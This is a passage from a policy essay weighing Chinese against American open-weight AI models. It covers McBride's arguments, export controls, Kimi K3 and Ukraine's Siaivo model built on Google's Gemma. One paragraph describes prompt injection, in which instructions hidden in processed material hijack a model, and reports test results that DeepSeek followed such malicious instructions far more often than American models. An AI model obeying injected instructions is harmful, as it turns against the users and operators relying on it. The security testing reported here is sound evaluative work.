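Milton Mueller, a scholar of internet governance, objects more broadly that firms, not nations, compete in AI. Much of the evidence fits his view. Alibaba gives away its Qwen models partly to sell cloud services, so downloads benefit the company first. DeepSeek seems to have succeeded with little or no direct state support, and American companies build on Chinese models because they are cheap and good. But governments can use an advantage that a company has won, as the US government does when it decides who may buy Nvidia's chips.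 China's government could do the same with Huawei's cloud. Mueller fairly corrects McBride's habit of treating each release as a national move, but he doesn't show that the releases have no national consequences.

### The AI Action Plan

R1 changed American policy quickly. President Trump called it "a wake-up call", and his AI adviser David Sacks cited it as a reason to deregulate. In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which treats open-weight models as an asset for American innovation and security, and calls for stronger export controls.

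That combination is close to what McBride recommended in February, when he said the United States had "the protect side down" and needed to do more to promote its technology. The resemblance is not evidence that he influenced the plan, because many people were saying similar things after R1, and Sacks's argument shows that they were responding in large part to the model itself.

Dean Ball, who helped draft the plan as a White House adviser, later became head of strategic futures at OpenAI. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports that in July 2026 he warned of "full AI communism" if open-weight models came to dominate the market. This does not necessarily contradict the plan, since one can support American open models as part of the market and still fear a market with little else. But his worry does apply to McBride's remedy, because free models of the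 highest quality would undercut the American companies that pay for the most advanced research.

### Kimi K3

Ball was responding to Kimi K3, which the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI unveiled on 17 July 2026. Uren reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked it third among all models, open or closed. Three days after the unveiling, Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions because it had run out of computing capacity. It published the weights on 27 July, making K3 the largest open-weight model yet, at 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Feng (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans on Chinese open source*. Alibaba and Huawei had already adapted systems built on their own chips to run it.

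Moonshot had hit the same limit as DeepSeek, and open release again offered a way round it. That helps less with a model as big as K3, because only a well-equipped data centre can host it, and countries that download it for free may still need permission to buy the hardware. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted sales of AI chips to third-party data centres in countries under US arms embargoes and required licences for five more, as Johnson (2026) reports in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*.

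In response to K3, a White House official accused Moonshot of using banned Nvidia chips and distilling American models. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputed this (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that sanctions and the Entity List were "on the table". The Entity List names foreign organisations that American companies may not supply without a licence. A month earlier, officials had approved adding DeepSeek to the list, but the administration held back to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*).

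Ball and Lambert both doubted that distillation explained K3's performance. If they are wrong, part of China's lead in open models depends on American closed ones, and American labs might slow China's progress by defending better against distillation.

### The letter and the threatened ban

On 24 July Huang promoted a letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", that asked Washington to avoid "premature restrictions on downloadable AI models". It did not mention China, although it appeared four days after reports that the administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* points out that none of the first signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, reports that by 2 August 235 companies had signed and OpenAI had joined them.

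The signatories share McBride's conclusion, but many also have money at stake. Nvidia sells chips whichever model its customers run, and cloud companies can charge for hosting a model somebody else paid to train. The letter, as Microsoft published it, defends distillation as an ordinary technique and calls for "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful copying.

A ban on Chinese models would do little for McBride's cause, because it could keep them out of American companies but would not stop a ministry in Africa or Southeast Asia from downloading them. Listing Moonshot would restrict what Americans could sell to it, but would not by itself remove K3 from anyone's computer. Americans could still use Chinese models in early December, though Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, thought that a single cyberattack using one could change that.

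Beijing might do more than Washington to end China's lead. Uren describes reports that the Chinese government was considering export limits on new open-weight models, and he expects it to grow uneasy about powerful models whose safeguards anyone can remove. In 2025, Heim asked McBride whether the Communist Party would keep allowing open releases. McBride thought it would, and repeated his 2024 points about China's control of the internet and its reliance on open-source technology. Moonshot published K3 on schedule, which supports McBride's prediction so far, but he was answering a question about censorship, and hacking gives the Chinese government a different reason to intervene.

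### Whether American open models can catch up

McBride's forecast has held up well. Chinese developers lead by every count of open-model use, and they took the lead sooner than most people in Washington expected. The evidence for his remedy is weaker. Washington officially encouraged open models in July 2025, and the next month OpenAI released gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Gpt-oss soon passed Mistral's long-established models in adoption, but China's lead in cumulative downloads still grew from 23 million in August 2025 to 428 million in March 2026.

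Better American open models began to arrive late in 2026. Lambert measures how far behind an open model is by how long ago a closed model first reached the same score. By that measure, the best Chinese open models have been four to six months behind and the best American ones eight or nine. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was about six months behind, although Kimi K3.1 Pro still scored higher. According to Lambert, Amazon's chief executive said customers wanted a good open model of their own and worried about depending on China. McBride had predicted this demand, and Amazon responded to it for commercial reasons.

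Ergo's licence is more restrictive than R1's because it includes revenue-sharing terms and an acceptable-use policy. Florian Brand, Lambert's co-host, called the spread of such licences "two steps backwards". These licences could deter the foreign businesses that McBride hopes to win over.

The main shortage may be skilled people rather than money. Dylan Patel, who runs the research firm SemiAnalysis, says most of the best people work at a few big American labs, and that smaller American developers cannot match Moonshot's skill just by spending a few billion dollars. Nvidia had been the largest exception to American companies' preference for closed models, but Huang resigned in November 2026, and Lambert expects much of the company's funding for open models to end.

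Because users abandoned Llama so quickly, American developers have a real chance of winning them back, but they could also lose them again within a year. A government that took McBride's advice would therefore have to support a series of models, not just one. The April 2025 essay asks Washington to "actively support" American open models but does not estimate what that would cost.

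## Ukraine's choice of an American open model, and what allies gain

In late 2025, while many developers were moving to Chinese models, Ukraine's digital ministry and Kyivstar, the country's largest mobile operator, chose Google's open-weight Gemma as the base for a national language model. Ukrainians later voted to call it Siaivo ("radiance"). According to Reuters' *Ukraine developing independent AI system with Google open technology, ministry says* (2025), the ministry avoided closed systems such as ChatGPT because the army planned to build AI into the software it uses to coordinate troops and monitor the enemy. It also rejected the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen. This is close to what McBride hoped for in 2024, because a democracy wanted a model it could keep and change, and an American company supplied one.

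Ukraine is an easy case for McBride, though, because it depends on American help and is at war with Russia, which has close ties to Beijing. The ministry also considered Meta's Llama and France's Mistral, so it would probably have chosen another Western model if Google had published nothing. The decision is good evidence that allies want Western open models, but weak evidence of demand in Africa and Southeast Asia, where Chinese suppliers are stronger and the war in Ukraine matters less.

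### What Ukraine adapts and what it still borrows

Kyivstar is funding and leading the project and will then hand the model to the state, according to Digital State UA's *Ukraine Moves Toward a Sovereign AI Model*. The ministry's head of AI, quoted in Odessa Journal's *A Ukrainian LLM will be trained using Google's Gemma model*, said the main criteria were how well a model already handled Ukrainian and how controllable it was in training.

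Developing Telecoms' *Ukraine to build national AI model on Google's Gemma with Kyivstar* lists the planned changes: a better tokenizer, further training on Ukrainian texts, and local tests. A tokenizer cuts text into the fragments a model processes. One designed mainly for English tends to break Ukrainian words into many small pieces, which makes the model slower and more expensive to run. The training texts come from about 90 state bodies, universities, media outlets and research institutions. The state archives alone supplied over 10 terabytes, some of it still on paper, as InternetUA's *Від "Дії" до "Мрії"* (2026) reports.

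The work is late. The partners first planned to launch a version by December 2025, then by the end of spring 2026. *"Сяйво" не зійшло за графіком*, an article in the Ukrainian business newspaper Економічна правда, explains that the team first had to train a small model with four billion parameters to rehearse the process. The ministry now plans to open a test version to the public in January 2027. Gemma 3, the base it originally chose, came out in March 2025 and will be almost two years old by then, although Економічна правда has since reported that the base is the newer Gemma 4. Siaivo shows what an ally wants from an open model, but nobody can yet judge how well it works.

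Ukraine still relies on American companies. Google is supplying processors outside Ukraine to train the model, which is then to move to Ukrainian data centres, though the country has few of them. In June 2026 Kyivstar signed a memorandum with the economy ministry to build domestic AI computing. Kyivstar's chief executive told Lo Nostro and Marchandon (2026), in *Ukraine plans domestic AI computing capacity with Kyivstar*, that the first phase could need at least 3 to 5 megawatts and tens of millions of dollars. He called the military the biggest user of Ukrainian AI and said its computing could not run abroad.

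Oleksandr Bornyakov, then Ukraine's acting digital minister, defends the arrangement in a foreword to the Tony Blair Institute's *Open Source* (2026). He writes that sovereignty means "owning the adaptation layer, not paying for a black box". The first half is reasonable, because Ukraine will own the data, the tests and the adapted weights, and Google cannot take them back. The second half is overstated, because the institute's own paper calls AI models black boxes.

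### Political bias in a model's answers

McBride's claim that American models carry democratic values could mean that they give fairer answers, bring democratic rules with them, or win goodwill for the United States. Only the first of these has been tested much.

In September 2025, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones, in part on politically sensitive questions. NIST (2025) reports that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate and misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such narratives in 5 per cent of its English answers and 12 per cent of its Chinese ones.

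The bias is real, but most answers did not show it, even on questions chosen to bring it out. The test's design also favours American models. CAISI belongs to a government competing with China, and it counted only the Chinese Communist Party's narratives, so an American model with a different slant would have scored well. CAISI tested American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, but MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* points out that it left out xAI's Grok, which has produced misinformation and hateful language.

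Other kinds of bias do not follow the developer's nationality. In *Hawkish AI?*, Reynolds, Jensen and Atalan tested models on more than 400 crisis scenarios based on real disputes between states. DeepSeek tended towards hawkish responses, but so did Google's Gemini, a small Llama model and Alibaba's Qwen2. OpenAI's GPT-4o was significantly less hawkish. A foreign ministry choosing a model for crisis planning would therefore learn little about how hawkish it is from the nationality of its developer.

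CAISI's security results probably matter more to Ukraine. Bornyakov expects attacks on Siaivo as soon as it appears, including prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model processes. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) reports that DeepSeek's most secure model was on average 12 times more likely than American frontier models to follow such malicious instructions. That gives any government, democratic or not, a practical reason to avoid DeepSeek. Ukraine plans to publish Siaivo's base version, so Russian hackers will be able to practise on a copy.

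### Whether fine-tuning can change a model's values

Adopters can remove at least some of the slant. In February 2025 Perplexity, an American AI search company, retrained DeepSeek R1 to answer questions on subjects that the Chinese government censors, and published the result as R1 1776. Perplexity reported that the new version answered these questions and reasoned about as well as the original, but it was testing its own product on subjects it had selected. Adopters also have to notice a bias before they can correct it this way, and some biases may be hard to notice. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Other AI Race* (2025) warns that Chinese models could favour China through subtle design choices without repeating propaganda.

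A censor could use the same technique in reverse, training an American model on a few thousand questions to give the official answers, probably at a similar cost. Chinese researchers have already adapted Llama for the PLA by building ChatBIT on it. The Tony Blair Institute counts the ability of governments to reorient adapted models "to fit national values" as an advantage, but authoritarian governments can also reorient them to fit their own values.

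Ukraine intends to use this freedom to change the model. The *Siaivo* page of Ukraine's Ministry of Digital Transformation links to an interview headlined "Ukraine's LLM will definitely know whose Crimea it is". More than 70 specialists are assessing the model's language, history, ethics and science, and expert committees make binding decisions on how it handles such matters. If Siaivo reflects democratic values, it will be mostly because of these experts. Google's contribution was to allow the changes, which Alibaba would also have allowed.

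McBride's point holds only for a model's defaults. Most businesses that download a model want it to summarise contracts or write code and will never check how it answers questions about Taiwan, so any slant it came with will stay. This is a reason to prefer that American models be widely used, but a much weaker one than the spread of democracy would be.

### Rules, standards and goodwill

McBride returned to standards in *Shaping the World's AI Future*, written with Kayla Blomquist and published by Just Security on 25 April 2025, six days after the RealClearDefense essay. He and Blomquist argue that the country with the most advanced AI may not win the most users, and they judge an exported system by three attributes. Quality means it works reliably and buyers have evidence of this. Reach means people can get it, which depends on local infrastructure. Adaptability means it suits different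 languages, cultures and kinds of work.

The essay gives open models a smaller role than McBride gave them in 2024. McBride and Blomquist describe them as one of the clearest routes to adaptability, "though there are likely security tradeoffs". They say it is uncertain whether the American emphasis on control or the Chinese emphasis on diffusion will succeed. They want Washington to invest in ways of proving that its AI is trustworthy and to support exports through bodies such as the Export–Import Bank.

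Their scheme fits Ukraine quite well. Ukraine chose Gemma for its adaptability, because it handled many languages. McBride and Blomquist nevertheless thought Chinese developers were doing more for neglected languages than leading American ones were. Ukraine's shortage of data centres is a problem of reach, and publishing more models will not solve it.

The essay argues that balancing the three attributes will be crucial in deciding whose "approaches, values, and standards" shape the world's technology. The most plausible way it offers for this to happen is through testing. If foreign regulators adopt American methods for judging whether AI is reliable, they may adopt American priorities too. But they could use those methods on a Chinese model. Carnegie Endowment suggests that American companies could spread good practice by raising security requirements in data centres and adding safeguards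 against misuse. A company can impose such rules on a service it runs but can hardly enforce them on a model that others have downloaded, as Meta found with ChatBIT.

Kyivstar said that choosing Google strengthened Ukraine's ties with the United States, which Kyivstar's listing on the Nasdaq stock exchange had already deepened. Those ties predate the choice of model and help to explain it. There is no evidence yet that using Gemma makes Ukrainians think better of America, and many of Siaivo's users may never learn that Siaivo is built on a Google model.

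### Open software and innovation

The usual evidence that openness promotes innovation comes from software. The Tony Blair Institute cites an estimate that the average country's GDP would be 2.2 per cent lower in the long run if no country contributed to open-source software. The economists Knut Blind and Torben Schubert reached this figure by relating countries' GDP over time to their open-source contributions, accounting for research spending and patents. With this method, it is hard to separate the effect of shared code from other factors that raise both GDP and open-source contributions.

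The figure comes from comparing today's world with one in which nobody shares code. Even if it is right, it does not measure what a country gains by leading, which is McBride's question.

There are also reasons to doubt that the result carries over to model weights. A programmer who fixes a fault in Linux can submit the fix for inclusion in everyone's next copy. Ukraine's improvements to Gemma reach Google's model only if Google obtains the data and trains on it. Ordinary software costs almost nothing to run, whereas a large model needs expensive processors for every answer. A useful program can last for decades, but the institute expects national models to fall behind the frontier within months.

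INSAIT, a Bulgarian research institute, adapted Gemma 2 to Ukrainian as MamayLM, then made a new version from Gemma 3. INSAIT reports that this version beats open models up to five times its size on Ukrainian tests, and it runs on a single graphics processor. A small team could not have done this with a model whose developer kept the weights private. But INSAIT had to repeat the adaptation when Google released a better model. The texts and tests can be reused with a new model, so they may be the best investment for a country like Ukraine, which plans to publish its datasets alongside Siaivo.

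The institute reports that 63 per cent of companies already use an open model. This shows that open models are useful, but not how much companies would have lost by paying for closed ones. McBride needs to know that loss, but there is no estimate for weights comparable to the one for software.

### From American leadership to the agency of allies

In his essays for Just Security, McBride asked how the United States could gain influence over countries that use AI without building the best models. In January 2026, he and four colleagues looked at the problem from those countries' side in the Tony Blair Institute's *Sovereignty in the Age of AI*, which advises governments on keeping control of their choices when American and Chinese companies own most of the technology. The United States has about 75 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity and China 15 per cent, so McBride and his colleagues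 consider self-sufficiency impossible for nearly every country.

The paper defines sovereignty as the ability to make deliberate choices despite this dependence. A government should control what it cannot risk losing, such as sensitive data, and use regulation and purchasing to steer what it can influence. It should depend on others for the rest, with more than one supplier if possible. Ukraine controls its archives and will control the finished model, but it depends on foreign chips and on Google for new versions of Gemma.

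Open-weight models appear in only one of the paper's seven recommendations, which pairs them with small models for local needs. The first recommendation is to secure access to frontier models, and the strongest of those are closed. McBride's 2026 position is therefore more balanced than his 2024 essays suggest. He thinks a middle power should use open models where it needs control and closed ones where it needs the best performance.

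The Tony Blair Institute's February 2026 paper, *Open-source AI critical for middle powers' global standing*, goes further, but its lead author is Guy Ward-Jackson and it does not mention McBride, so its views should not be attributed to him. The paper discourages governments from training national models from scratch. It recommends that they adapt existing ones, mainly to develop local skills, and spend more on data, tools and the maintenance of shared software. It also opposes fixed quotas for buying open source, which it says tend not to work.

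Its advice on bargaining is the least convenient for Washington. The paper says that the United States and China both promote open models to tie other countries to their technology. It recommends that middle powers agree on common tests and buy together so they can demand better terms from large suppliers, many of which are American. An ally that followed this advice would be more capable and less exposed to China, but also better able to refuse American requests.

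### The leverage that openness gives up

The Carnegie Endowment argues that if American companies supply the world's AI infrastructure, Washington will have "a lever to deny adversaries access". McBride's 2023 essay relied on the same kind of power. An open-weight release gives up much of that power, because neither Google nor the US government can switch off a copy of Gemma in Kyiv. Washington could still restrict chips or cloud services, but it could do that whichever model Ukraine used.

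McBride could reply that the United States does not need power over Ukraine and gains enough if its allies stay free of Chinese influence. This is the most sensible version of his argument, but if downloading an American model gives the United States no power over Ukraine, then downloading a Chinese one gives China no power over Kenya. To show that Chinese models are more dangerous, McBride has to point to hidden flaws, political slant, or the cloud services and equipment that Chinese companies sell with them.

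The US government showed in June 2026 why allies might want a model that nobody can withdraw. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Anthropic restored them on 1 July. An allied ministry that had built a service on either model would have had to find a substitute for 19 days, with no say in the decision and no way of knowing when access would return. In January, McBride and his colleagues had advised governments to keep a fallback in case they lost access to foreign systems.

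An open-weight model is a good fallback but an imperfect replacement. It would have kept a translation service or a benefits chatbot running, but probably not work that needed the strongest model available. It also doesn't guarantee access to the next version, because the government could use similar powers to stop an American company from publishing one. Ukraine would keep the Gemma model it has, but that model would fall behind newer ones.

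For McBride, the episode is still one of the better arguments for American open models. Each time Washington cuts off a closed model, foreign governments have more reason to keep an open one in reserve. If American open models are poor or out of date, some of those governments will choose Qwen or Kimi.
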